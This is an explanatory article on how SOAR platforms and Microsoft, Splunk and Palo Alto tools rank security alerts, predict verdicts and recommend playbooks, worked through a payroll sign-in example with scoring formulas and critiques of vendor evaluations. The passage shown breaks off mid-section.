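# AI-assisted alert ranking and playbook recommendation in SOAR platforms, and analyst approval of automated responses

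## How an alert becomes a response

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Its analysts spend much of their time on alerts, which are notices of possible attacks from detection tools. Most SOCs receive more alerts than they can read. Vendors sell tools that automate parts of this work and now add models that rank alerts, estimate whether an alert reflects a real attack, look up similar past cases and recommend a response.

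*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a poll by the training organisation SANS, found that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC was only 2 to 10 people, although 79% of SOCs run around the clock. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour as three tiers. Tier 1 sorts new alerts, tier 2 investigates those tier 1 passes on, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for attacks that no tool has flagged.

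Alerts start with logs, the records that devices and programs keep of events such as sign-ins, program starts and blocked connections. According to *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), the systems in one SOC produced up to 100 gigabytes of data a day, in various formats and across many servers. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the logs, converts them to a common set of fields and raises an alert when a log or a combination of logs matches a detection rule. Other tools raise their own alerts, particularly the endpoint agents that monitor individual laptops and servers.

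A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform takes in these alerts and connects to the organisation's other security tools. It runs playbooks, which are stored workflows of investigation and response steps. A playbook can look up a network address in a reputation service, open a ticket or block traffic at a firewall.

### One sign-in and one script

Suppose a payroll employee's account can open salary records and staff bank details. One morning the company's identity system logs a successful sign-in to that account from a country where the account has never signed in. The log entry holds little more than the account name, time, network address, country and outcome. A rule in the SIEM compares the country with the account's history, finds no match and raises an alert. Forty minutes later the endpoint agent on the employee's laptop records a script that no other machine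 in the department has run, and raises a second alert.

Both alerts concern the same employee, so the software groups them into one incident, which an analyst handles as a single case. In *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) call this grouping "correlation" and distinguish it from deciding which incident an analyst should open first.

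Either alert alone is weak evidence. Intezer (2026), which sells automated alert investigation, analysed more than 25 million alerts and found that only about 2% of those for odd locations or "impossible travel" (two sign-ins too far apart for one traveller) indicated a real compromise. Most of the false alarms came from mobile use, overlapping security tools and VPNs, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else. The figure comes from a press release and is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The script could just as well be a repair that the IT department installed overnight.

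In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) call an alert a "benign trigger" if its rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate in that environment. An analyst can dismiss such an alert only after checking local facts, such as whether the employee is on holiday or whether IT deployed anything last night. The two alerts together are more worrying than either alone, because an intruder with a stolen password could well leave this trail, but the analyst can't learn those local facts from the alerts.

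### The playbook

Kremer, Wudali and colleagues (2023), in *IC-SECURE*, a paper on software that helps analysts write playbooks, represent a playbook as a directed graph. Each node is a security tool set up to perform an action, and each arrow gives the order of steps and any condition for moving on. A playbook for the payroll incident might look like this:

| Step | Kind | Next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the reputation of the sign-in address | Investigation | 2 |
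| 2. Check the employee's travel, leave and VPN use | Investigation | 3 |
| 3. Fetch the script and find out which program started it | Investigation | 4 |
| 4. Decide whether the findings point to an attack | Condition | If yes, 5; if no, 8 |
| 5. Ask an analyst to approve containment | Approval gate | If approved, 6; if refused, 8 |
| 6. Cut the laptop off from the network | Containment | 7 |
| 7. Disable the account and end its open sessions | Containment | 8 |
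| 8. Record the findings and the outcome in the case | Record | End |

Steps 1 to 3 only read information. Steps 6 and 7 make changes to limit the attack, and both are ordinary responses to this kind of evidence. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) illustrates its system with an alert about failed logins followed by a successful one from an unfamiliar address. The remedies listed under the alert are to isolate the machine and reset the user's credentials.

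If the employee is on holiday and only wanted to see a payslip, step 7 locks out a legitimate user. If the laptop also sends the monthly payment file to the bank, step 6 may delay everyone's wages. This disruption is the action impact of a response. It has little to do with the severity of the alert, so an alert of modest severity can trigger a very disruptive playbook.

A fixed rule normally attaches the playbook to the alert. For example, if the alert type is "sign-in from a new country", the rule runs the account-compromise playbook. Kremer and colleagues write such rules as a function from detection rules to playbooks, *f: AR → PB*. The only input is the detection rule that matched, so a sales director who flies every week and a payroll clerk who never travels get the same playbook for that alert. The payroll incident also contains two alert types, so this mapping might start one playbook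 for the sign-in and another for the script, with neither written for the combination. An alert of a new type gets no suitable playbook until somebody writes one.

Whoever builds the playbook decides whether a person reviews the case before containment. Splunk's *Creating and using playbooks in SOAR* describes both designs among the platform's five most-used playbooks. One investigates phishing emails and contains them automatically. Another gathers context about suspicious network activity, presents the case to an analyst, and sends a block to the enforcement tools only if the analyst approves it.

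### Where a model can enter

Nothing in the table requires machine learning, but a model can be used at four points. The first is ranking, which happens before the playbook has done anything for the analyst. A ranking model gives the payroll incident a priority score, which sets its place in the queue. At step 4, a model can propose a verdict on whether the incident is a real attack, a false alarm, or real but harmless activity. To help with that judgement, a model can retrieve similar past incidents, such as last summer's sign-in by the same employee, which an analyst attributed to a holiday and closed. Finally, a model can suggest the response, either a whole playbook in place of the fixed mapping or a single action such as isolating the laptop.

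Commercial products already cover all four. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes one Microsoft feature that provides three of them: a recommended grade (the verdict), similar incidents and recommended actions. Freitas and colleagues present the separate Microsoft system that does the ranking. They stress that priority differs from verdict, because a real attack with low impact may rightly wait behind other incidents.

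A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose and run the investigation steps. It takes over steps 1 to 3 and then gives a verdict, so it expands the verdict point rather than adding a fifth point.

A person can approve a response only at step 5, and what the analyst sees there depends on all the earlier steps. A low priority score can leave the incident unopened for days. The analyst can catch a wrongful containment at step 5, but not a wrongful dismissal, because a mistaken "harmless" verdict at step 4 sends the playbook straight to step 8.

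Many SOCs have not decided where AI fits in their workflow. ITWeb's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* reports second-hand that 79% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

### Cortex XSOAR and Splunk SOAR

Palo Alto Networks bought the company Demisto and renamed its product Cortex XSOAR. Palo Alto Networks' *Features introduced in this release* (2026) covers version 8.13 of the edition that customers run on their own servers. D3 Security's *Cortex AgentiX vs D3 Morpheus* (2026), a competitor's sales page, dates version 8.15 to July 2026. It adds that XSOAR as a whole has no end-of-life notice, though versions 6.12 and 6.13 lost support on 30 June. XSOAR's named successor is Cortex AgentiX, which is built around AI agents. Techzine reported that AgentiX was available inside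 Cortex XSIAM, Palo Alto's SIEM-type platform, and that a standalone version to replace XSOAR would follow in early 2026. According to D3 Security's *Consolidate SOAR + Alert Automation* (2026), XSIAM is a separate product, and customers can leave XSOAR without adopting it.

Splunk SOAR began as Phantom, which Splunk bought. Cisco now owns Splunk. Splunk released version 8.7.0 of the on-premises edition on 2 September 2026 and supports each minor version for 24 months (Splunk, 2026). The company's SIEM, Splunk Enterprise Security, is a separate product, but customers who pair its 8.x versions with SOAR 6.3 or later get a single workflow for detection, investigation and response, according to Splunk staff.

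### How many alerts go unread

Freitas and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that large organisations can see up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them, citing "prior work". That work is a paper Freitas and Gharib released two months earlier, which bases the figures on "internal measurements" at Microsoft. Freitas and Gharib don't limit the claim to large organisations, and they don't say how many organisations they measured, for how long, or what counts as resolved.

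"Up to" also makes 232 a maximum, so we can't infer the number for an ordinary day from it. An analyst may also have looked at an unresolved incident and never closed the ticket. The figure is decent evidence that some Microsoft customers have queues they cannot clear, but it doesn't show how common such customers are.

Counts of alerts vary even more. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in SOCs, notes that no standard benchmark exists and that reports range from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand. It also cites a median of roughly 100 a day, with the largest organisations near 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with the highest reports. The figures probably differ partly because some count alerts before filtering and others after. In the SOC that *SherAgent* (2026) covers, detection tools raise thousands of raw alerts daily, and hundreds still need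 manual investigation after software filters out noise and duplicates.

Surveys at least agree that a good part of the queue goes unread, though not on how much:

- 28% of alerts go uninvestigated in a poll of 250 security professionals by Prophet Security, which Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports.
- Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) puts the uninvestigated share at 42%.
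- Vectra AI asked 1,450 professionals and arrived at 63% unaddressed, according to Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn*.

All three companies sell products for this problem, and respondents may not take "uninvestigated" and "unaddressed" to mean the same thing. A vendor would have less reason to invent one result in the Vectra AI survey. Daily alerts fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, yet teams still spent an average of two and a half hours a day sorting them.

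### What counts as a mistake

A person or machine sorting alerts can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless alert treated as an attack. A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack dismissed as harmless. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that were real attacks, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of real attacks that were flagged, so missed attacks lower it.

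Tsegai and colleagues tested language-model systems on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack and 1,022 did not. Their own system passed about 230 alerts to analysts. By the percentages they report, about 218 of these were attack alerts and 12 were harmless, a precision of about 95%. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, for a recall of 97%. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a system that closed every alert would be right 82% of the time and miss the entire attack.

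An analyst who spends time on a false positive finds out that it was one. A wrongly closed alert is harder to catch because, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, it may get no further review, so the attack behind it can continue unnoticed.

Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. In the test, 18% of the alerts were attack alerts, but Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would include one real attack. If the system made errors at the same rates as in the test (a generous assumption, since the test replayed a single scenario), it would wrongly flag about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. Analysts would then receive about 117 false alarms along with the one real attack, and precision would drop from 95% to below 1%, with recall unchanged.

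## Ranking the queue

When attacks are this rare and analysts can't open every incident, the order of the queue largely determines which ones they read. The simplest order is by arrival time. With the newest incidents on top, the payroll incident, whatever it contains, moves down as soon as the next batch of routine alerts comes in.

Analysts can instead sort by severity, the low, medium or high label that a detection rule attaches to its alerts. With so few levels, a busy queue may hold thirty "high" incidents that severity cannot rank. Freitas and colleagues point out that the labels are also inconsistent, especially for rules that customers write themselves and for alerts from other vendors' products. Sorting by the number of alerts in an incident gives a finer order but ranks noisy incidents too high. An incident with 200 alerts from a faulty rule on one server outranks the payroll incident,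 which has two.

### Adding up risk points

Splunk's alternative is risk-based alerting. A detection rule can record a suspicious event as an "intermediate finding" instead of sending it to the queue. The finding names a user or device (an "entity") and gives it risk points. According to Splunk, a second rule adds up each entity's points and alerts analysts only when the total passes a threshold. The default is 100 points within 24 hours, which customers can change. The search that Splunk published for an older version adds up the points and checks whether the total is "greater than 100", without using a learned model.

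Splunk lists score levels of 20 points for informational events, 40 for low risk, 60 for medium, 80 for high and 100 for critical. Suppose the sign-in rule gives the payroll employee 40 points and the script rule gives her 60. Nothing reaches the queue, because her total of 100 must be exceeded, not just met. If the script rule assigns its points to the laptop instead, the employee has only 40 points and the laptop 60. A risk factor can fix the first case. In an example from Splunk, an analyst multiplies the points of privileged users by 1.5, and the same factor for payroll staff would raise the employee's total to 150.

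Other alerts in the same documentation cover longer periods. One detects events from three data sources on a single machine over three days. Another detects several tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, over seven days. These can catch a slow intruder whose activity never adds up to 100 points in one day.

Harmless activity also adds to an entity's risk score. Six informational findings total 120 points, which is above the default alert threshold of 100. The Splunk employee 7thdrxn warns in *Operationalizing Entity Risk Scoring in Splunk Enterprise Security 8.3+* that the score can keep growing until it mostly reflects a rule that needs tuning. Resetting a score can also delay later alerts. An analyst clears a score of 180 by entering −180, but once the original events fall out of the time window, the score stays at −180 for a while. During that time, an intruder's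 activity would have to add more than 280 points to trigger the default alert.

Version 8.3 of Enterprise Security added a second measure, the Entity Risk Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers seven days. As Splunk describes it, the calculation first scales each rule's contribution by the average of three multipliers. They are higher if the rule rarely fires for this entity, if it rarely fires anywhere in the organisation, and if its past findings were mostly true positives. The score is then a weighted average of five quantities:

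- the total of all points
- the highest single score
- the number of findings that score 50 or more
- the number of findings overall
- the total when each rule counts only once, at its highest score

This measure distinguishes the payroll clerk from the sales director who flies every week. The sign-in rule fires constantly for the director, so it has a lower multiplier for him. The multipliers come from the customer's own data, but Splunk describes a formula rather than a trained model and gives no weights for the five quantities.

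Enterprise Security computes both scores, and Splunk SOAR only uses them. Splunk's *See descriptions of playbooks in the Risk Notable Playbook Pack* describes one playbook that copies the severity into the SOAR case and another that investigates automatically based on a risk threshold, 250 by default. A third automatically contains devices and accounts with high risk scores or confirmed threats. If it runs on the score alone, it treats a high priority score as a confirmed threat and could cut off a laptop whose points came from a noisy rule.

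### Scoring in the Cortex products

Palo Alto Networks combines rules with a learned score. According to the company's *Incident scoring*, customers of its detection product Cortex XDR can write rules that give points to alerts involving particular users, groups, hosts or addresses. An incident's score is the total across its alerts. By default, a rule counts only for the first alert it matches in an incident. The company's *Case scoring* describes the same arrangement for Cortex XSIAM.

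The learned score, SmartScore, comes from several gradient-boosting models, which Palo Alto Networks combines with rules written by its security researchers. A gradient-boosting model is a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. According to Palo Alto Networks, a score that an analyst types in overrides a rule-based score, which in turn overrides SmartScore. If the SOC writes a rule that gives 20 points to any incident involving payroll staff, intending to raise those incidents in the queue, a payroll incident gets 20 even if SmartScore would have given it 90.

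SmartScore's explanations use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Palo Alto Networks' *Unlocking the Black Box* (2023) describes a further layer that turns these estimates into readable reasons. In one example, a driver installed with high permissions got a suspicious score because it was rare for that customer, but not an extreme one because it had set off only one alert. Neither of the company's posts on SmartScore gives an accuracy figure.

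Cortex XSOAR can set its own severity by rule. Palo Alto Networks' *Calculate Severity* playbook takes the highest level that any of seven checks returns, including checks on the reputation of addresses and files, on critical assets and on risky users identified by Cortex XDR. Because it takes the maximum, the playbook can't add weak signals together, so the payroll incident stays "medium" even if every check returns "medium".

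| Score | Product that computes it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk risk threshold | Enterprise Security | Rule: a sum |
| Splunk Entity Risk Score | Enterprise Security | Formula with multipliers from the customer's data |
| Cortex rule-based score | Cortex XDR or XSIAM | Rules that the customer writes |
| SmartScore | Cortex XDR or XSIAM | Learned model plus expert rules |
| XSOAR severity | Cortex XSOAR | Rule: a maximum |
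| Microsoft priority score | Microsoft Defender | Formula with rarity from data and multipliers set by experts |

XSOAR's severity is the only entry that a SOAR product works out for itself.

### Microsoft's formula

The last score in the table, Adaptive Incident Prioritization (AIP), is the only one with a detailed published method and a large evaluation. It ranks the incident queue in Microsoft Defender, where customers see it as "Queue Assistant". Microsoft calls it a machine-learning algorithm trained on anonymised data, which is generous, because AIP adapts BM25, a long-established formula for ranking search results, and doesn't learn from analysts' verdicts or clicks.

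BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query. The Microsoft blogger agharib (2026), in *Introducing AI-powered incident prioritization in Microsoft Defender*, explains the appeal: rare words count for more than common ones, repeating a word helps less each time, and long documents don't win merely by being long. A security queue has no query, so AIP scores each incident on its own contents. The "words" are components taken from the incident's alerts, in three families:

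- **Detection:** the product, the severity, the rule that fired and the quality tier of that rule.
- **Threat:** ATT&CK techniques, threat-intelligence matches and tags for scenarios.
- **Impact:** critical assets such as domain controllers (the servers that manage a company's accounts) and VIP users, and signs that Defender has already stepped in to disrupt an attack.

The first part of the formula measures how often a component appears in the incident, with diminishing returns:

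*tf = f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × ℓ/L))*

Here *f* is the number of times the component appears, *ℓ* is the number of components in the incident (repeats included), and *L* is the average *ℓ* across past incidents. The setting *k₁* controls how quickly repeats stop mattering, and *b* controls how strongly the formula adjusts for length. Microsoft uses *k₁* = 2 and *b* = 0.5.

For an incident of average length, this simplifies to 3*f*/(*f* + 2). A component seen once counts as 1, a component seen four times counts as 2, and the value stays below 3 however often the component appears. In an incident twice the average length, a single appearance counts as 0.75.

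The second part measures rarity:

*idf = log((N + 1) / (n + 1))*

*N* is the number of incidents in the training data and *n* is the number that contain the component. The data covers the last 30 days across all customers in a region, and Microsoft recalculates the figures daily. AIP ignores a component missing from the training data until a later training run includes it, because a new rule would otherwise look extremely rare and could push its incidents to the top of the queue.

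A rare component isn't always urgent. For example, a customer's custom rule may attach an unusual technique to routine activity. Microsoft's security researchers therefore multiply a component's rarity by a number between 0.1 and 2, with 1 as the default. In practice, they mostly use this to lower the scores of low-value components. AIP also keeps only the three rarest components per family from each alert. Freitas and colleagues chose three after examining 23 million alerts, 95% of which had at most three ATT&CK tags, though one outlier had 94.

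The incident's score is the sum over its distinct components:

*score = Σ (multiplier × idf × tf)*

Because the score is a plain sum, AIP can explain it exactly by showing the analyst the largest terms, whereas SHAP has to estimate contributions from a model that doesn't separate as neatly into terms. AIP's explanation can show that a rare technique added 7 points, but not whether the technique was part of an attack.

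Microsoft has also built a second multiplier, between 0.5 and 2, for each customer's preferences. Six requests in a row to see more of a component would double its weight. Customers can't use this multiplier yet, and the evaluation doesn't include it.

### The payroll incident, scored

Suppose the payroll incident has average length and only the four components below, though a real incident would have more. The frequencies are invented, the logarithms are natural, and every multiplier is 1.

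| Component | Share of past incidents | Rarity | Times seen | Counts as | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium severity | 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Sign-in rule | 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Script-execution technique | 1 in 20 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Script rule | 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |

The total is 10.9, which Defender would show as 11. Microsoft colours scores below 15 grey for low priority, scores from 15 to 85 orange, and scores above 85 red.

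If the sign-in rule fired four times instead of once, its contribution would double to 4.6, with everything else unchanged. A hundred repeats would raise it only to 6.8. New kinds of evidence affect the score much more. If the sign-in address matched threat intelligence about a ransomware group, a component present in 1 of 1,000 incidents, and the researchers had given that component the maximum multiplier of 2, the match would add 13.8 points and move the incident into the orange band.

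The multipliers can also lower an incident's score. If the researchers consider the script rule noisy and set its multiplier to 0.1, the rule's contribution falls from 4.6 points to about 0.5.

The table doesn't reflect the employee's access to everyone's bank details. AIP can account for that access only if the alert data includes a critical-asset tag, and Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on such tags. The formula also measures rarity across customers, so a sign-in from abroad gets the same weight at an airline as at a firm whose staff never travel. In Splunk's Entity Risk Score, those weights can differ.

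AIP rescores an incident whenever it changes, usually within seconds. When the script alert arrives 40 minutes after the sign-in, the payroll incident moves up without anyone re-sorting the queue.

### Agreement with experts

To test the ranking, Freitas and colleagues asked security researchers to review the queues of 1,000 customer organisations. Each queue had at least 50 incidents from at least 10 different detection rules. The reviewers went through every active incident and chose the 20 that deserved attention first, based on factors such as business impact and signs that an attack was still spreading. They didn't see AIP's scores or any other method's ranking.

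The measure was precision at K, the share of a method's top K incidents that were also in the experts' top K. It measures agreement with the experts, unlike precision in the previous section. AIP's precision of 92.8% at K = 10 means that about nine of its top ten incidents were also in the experts' top ten.

| Order | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.7% | 9.5% | 18.9% |
| Arrival time | 9.9% | 13.7% | 21.2% |
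| Number of alerts | 37.1% | 46.7% | 59.4% |
| Highest severity | 53.1% | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| Plain BM25 | 77.5% | 78.6% | 80.3% |
| BM25 with the cap of three | 78.1% | 79.3% | 81.0% |
| BM25 with expert multipliers | 87.1% | 90.3% | 94.4% |
| Full AIP | 89.2% | 92.8% | 96.9% |

Ranking by arrival time is barely better than random order. Ranking by severity does clearly better, getting about half of the top ten right, but it leaves about five urgent incidents further down the queue. The random row's score of 9.5% at ten implies queues of roughly a hundred incidents. The top 20 is therefore about a fifth of the queue, and some of the rise from left to right comes from choosing more incidents.

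Plain BM25, which uses no expert multipliers, scores 26.5 points higher than severity ranking. Full AIP adds another 14.2 points. The multipliers alone add 11.7 and the cap alone adds 0.7, so most of the improvement over plain BM25 comes from weights that experts set by hand. Microsoft keeps the table of multipliers secret, so outsiders can't check them.

Security researchers set the multipliers, and security researchers also produced the reference rankings. Blinding stopped the reviewers from copying AIP's answers, but the two groups may still share beliefs about which signals matter. The test shows that AIP orders a queue much as these experts would, but it doesn't measure how many incidents at the top turned out to be attacks or how many attacks sat at the bottom.

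The settings *k₁* and *b* also matter a lot. On a separate set of 261 queues, the chosen values reached 91.3% in the top ten. Ignoring repeats cut that to 71.0%, and full adjustment for length cut it to 76.5%. The best *k₁* was the largest value tried, so a higher one might do better.

Microsoft has released part of this test by adding priority labels to GUIDE, its public dataset of real incidents. The labels cover the experts' top 20 incidents in each of 499 organisations, or 9,980 in total. On GUIDE, BM25 with the cap matches 98.9% of the experts' top ten. Freitas and colleagues warn against comparing this figure with the 92.8%, because GUIDE is an older snapshot with fewer noisy outside products, and its public version lacks the expert multipliers.

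A score of 98.9% is surprisingly close agreement between a formula and human judgement. It leaves almost no room for a better method to score higher, and Freitas and colleagues do not report how often two experts picked the same incidents before settling their disagreements.

### What analysts did with the ranking

Freitas and colleagues also looked at what analysts clicked on after the launch. For each organisation and day, they took the incidents with a priority score of at least 80 or a "high" severity and compared AIP's top ten with the ten that a severity ranking would have chosen. The data covered 473,000 daily queues.

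Analysts opened alert details for 5.8% more of AIP's incidents, in relative terms, and total views were 17.5% higher. The two lists overlapped by about 80%. Where they differed, analysts were 56.3% more likely to look more closely at AIP's choices.

Analysts saw the queue in AIP's order, with AIP's ten incidents at the top of the screen and any that only the severity ranking would have chosen further down. People tend to open what they see first, so some of the difference would appear even if the two sets of incidents were equally urgent. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim a gain in productivity. Giving a random half of the organisations a queue in severity order would have separated the effect of position from that of urgency.

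Analysts kept the default order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions, which could reflect a good ranking or just habit. In a survey of 17 customers, all found the explanations helpful. Ten said the scores reflected priority, six answered "partially" and one answered "no". These customers chose to respond, so the survey is weak evidence about other customers.

### When analysts can read only so much

AIP ranks the whole queue and lets the SOC decide where to stop. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) instead require their methods to choose alerts for escalation while keeping the harmless share below a ceiling, 10% in the strictest case. This is a sensible way to state a small team's needs, since every wasted investigation delays another one.

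They compared three methods on 74,909 alerts from an Indonesian telecoms operator, about half of which analysts had judged to be threats:

- A reinforcement-learning policy learned which alerts to escalate from a reward for covering threats, acting quickly and avoiding false alarms.
- An isolation forest scored an alert as unusual if a few random splits of the data were enough to separate it from the rest.
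- An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce harmless alerts, scored an alert by how badly it reproduced it.

Ghifiardi and Rachman grouped alerts with identical features into 503 clusters and ranked them. Their main result favours the learned policy, with a reported harmless share of 0% in the top 32 clusters, compared with 0.7% for the autoencoder and 4.1% for the isolation forest.

This result is inconsistent with the individual alerts. Half of the policy's top 10,487 alerts were harmless, which is what picking at random would give. Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute this to arbitrary tie-breaking between alerts with equal scores. But for a small test with analysts, they drew 3,027 alerts from the policy's top 32 clusters, and only 43.3% were threats, which ties can't easily explain. The isolation forest's results are similarly inconsistent, since 37.7% of the alerts from its top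 55 clusters were threats, although its top 1,000 alerts were supposedly almost all threats.

Its good scores also depend heavily on one input, the category that the SIEM had already given each alert. That category alone separated threats from harmless alerts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen threat ranks above a randomly chosen harmless alert, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Without it, the isolation forest and the autoencoder both fell below 0.5, as they did at a second organisation whose SIEM recorded different fields.

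So the study is a poor guide to which method ranks best, but it does illustrate a limit of judging a ranking only by its top alerts. If the isolation forest's most favourable figures are taken at face value, 95.9% of its top 10,487 alerts were threats, but about three-quarters of all the threats in the data ranked lower.

The test with analysts raises doubts about relying on expert labels. Three analysts reviewed the same 2,000 unranked alerts and escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of them, agreeing no more often than by chance. They had less information than Microsoft's reviewers and no shared rubric, but their disagreement makes the lack of an agreement figure for AIP a more serious gap.

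It is still unclear whether a trained ranker could beat AIP. Freitas and colleagues left learned systems out of their comparison because those systems predict triage outcomes, not urgency.

### Staying low in the queue

An attacker who can't avoid detection can still try to keep the incident near the bottom of the queue. Freitas and colleagues describe two ways to try this against AIP. The attacker can avoid signals with high weights, so that any alerts that appear look common and minor, or trigger a component so often that it stops looking rare.

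The formula gives some protection against flooding. Rarity is a logarithm, so making a component ten times more common takes only 2.3 points off each count of it. The attacker would also have to appear in many incidents in the regional data, which would make them easier to notice.

AIP relies on several families of components, and on rescoring incidents as evidence arrives, to defend against the quieter approach. An intruder who makes the sign-in look ordinary may still trigger a rarer rule later, on a more important machine. Microsoft also monitors for sudden changes in how often components appear and in which ones contribute most to scores, and can return to an earlier version of the model if something looks wrong. Freitas and colleagues don't report testing any of these defences against a simulated attacker.

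## Predicting whether an alert is a real attack

If a real attack is wrongly labeled a false alarm, a playbook can close the incident for good based on that label, whereas an incident that is only ranked too low stays in the queue, where an analyst may eventually open it.

A classifier learns from cases that analysts have already handled. Each case supplies some inputs and a label, which is the analyst's verdict. For the payroll sign-in, the inputs might include the rule that fired, its severity and how often analysts dismissed that rule's alerts last month. Training finds patterns that connect inputs to labels, and the finished model turns a new alert's inputs into a score between 0 and 1.

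Someone then has to choose the thresholds. A playbook could close alerts that score below 0.05, escalate those above 0.90, and pass the rest to an analyst without a suggestion. Widening that middle band makes the automated verdicts more reliable but gives analysts more work.

The label records an analyst's decision, which may be wrong. If tired analysts dismiss every foreign sign-in at the end of a shift, the classifier learns to dismiss them too. *REFINE* (2026) points out that SOCs change their triage criteria over time and cites interviews in which managers and analysts disagreed. A model may therefore reproduce outdated criteria, or those of the analysts who worked the most shifts.

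### When one alert in a hundred is an attack

Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts belong to attacks. That share is probably higher than in practice, since Tsegai and colleagues describe SOCs that process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Suppose also that a classifier flags 95% of the attack alerts (its recall) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

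| | Flagged | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged alerts are real attacks, a precision of 16%. Analysts review about five harmless alerts for every attack they find. Another five attacks are among the 9,410 alerts that the model did not flag.

The classifier labels 95% of all alerts correctly, but software that dismissed every alert would be correct for 99% of them, or for 99.99% if only one alert in 10,000 were an attack. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Accuracy* (2025) announces a feature that suggests whether an alert is benign or malicious, and the accuracy in its title is lower than that 99.99%. An accuracy figure is nearly meaningless unless the buyer also knows how many attacks the test contained and how many the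 model found.

Lowering the threshold for escalation catches more attacks but also sends analysts more false alarms. If a lower threshold raised recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 20%, the model would miss one attack instead of five, but analysts would receive 2,079 alerts instead of 590. They would have to investigate about 370 more alerts for each extra attack found.

### The phishing classifier in Cortex XSOAR

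Cortex XSOAR customers can train a classifier on their own closed incidents, though Palo Alto Networks' *Machine Learning Models* describes it as mainly for phishing. The company's *Machine Learning Capabilities* (2024), which covers version 6.13, also lists a script that uses a web page's screenshot, code and address to detect phishing. Neither tool would assess the payroll sign-in. But if the intruder had stolen the password with a fake payslip email, and the employee had reported that email, the classifier could assess the report.

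Palo Alto Networks' *Create a Machine Learning Model*, written for version 6.14, describes how customers train a model. The customer picks a date range and the field in which analysts recorded the outcome, such as "Close Reason", then maps the values in that field to two or three verdicts. "Spear Phishing", "Malware" and "Ransomware" might all become "Phishing". Incidents with unmapped values, such as "Undetermined" or "Internal Phishing Test", stay out of the training data. By default the model reads only the subject and body of each email.

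The mapping limits which verdicts the model can report. If the customer merges spam with legitimate mail, the model can no longer distinguish the two, but it has more training examples for each verdict. Palo Alto Networks' *Use the Phishing Classifier in Production* suggests merging them if the three-way model performs poorly.

The two guides set different minimums for the number of examples. The version 6.14 page requires 50 incidents per verdict, while the production guide, for version 6.12, requires 100 and warns that a precise model may need more. Fifty is very few, because even a model that classified 50 new emails without a mistake could have a true error rate of nearly 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

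A script inside the playbook makes the prediction. Palo Alto Networks' *DBotPredictPhishingWords* outputs a label, a probability, and the words that counted for and against that label. The words help an analyst see why an email looked suspicious, but a genuine IT notice about an expiring password would contain many of the same ones. The script has a label probability threshold, 0.8 by default, and a separate confidence threshold below which it makes no prediction. When it makes no prediction, it returns an error unless the customer changes the setting, so whoever builds the playbook has to plan for emails with no verdict.

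The production guide sensibly recommends letting the model run for a while with no action attached, then displaying its predictions or using them to raise severity. Automatic closure comes last, preferably with a second condition. For example, a playbook might close an email only if the model predicts "legitimate" and no address or file in it has a bad reputation. *Machine Learning Models* lists a less cautious use, which is to handle only the incidents that the classifier marks as malicious. This would leave all the others unread. The production guide's disclaimer mentions only false positives, although the dangerous mistake in automatic closure is a phishing email that the model calls legitimate.

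Palo Alto Networks' *DBot Create Phishing Classifier V2 Job* playbook retrains a phishing classifier on a schedule, for example every week. If the classifier also closes incidents, its own verdicts can enter the next round of training as if analysts had reached them. Customers can prevent this with a query that leaves out automatically closed incidents, but the query is optional.

### Copilot Guided Response

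Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, which launched in April 2024, is trained on data from thousands of customers and covers far more than email. According to *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Microsoft retrains the triage model, which recommends verdicts, and the action model every week in each geographic region. Every 15 minutes, the system processes new alerts and makes recommendations for the incidents they belong to. The payroll incident could therefore get a verdict based on the sign-in alone, then a revised one after the script alert arrives. The first recommendation changes in only 2% of incidents.

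Microsoft builds the triage model's inputs in several steps:

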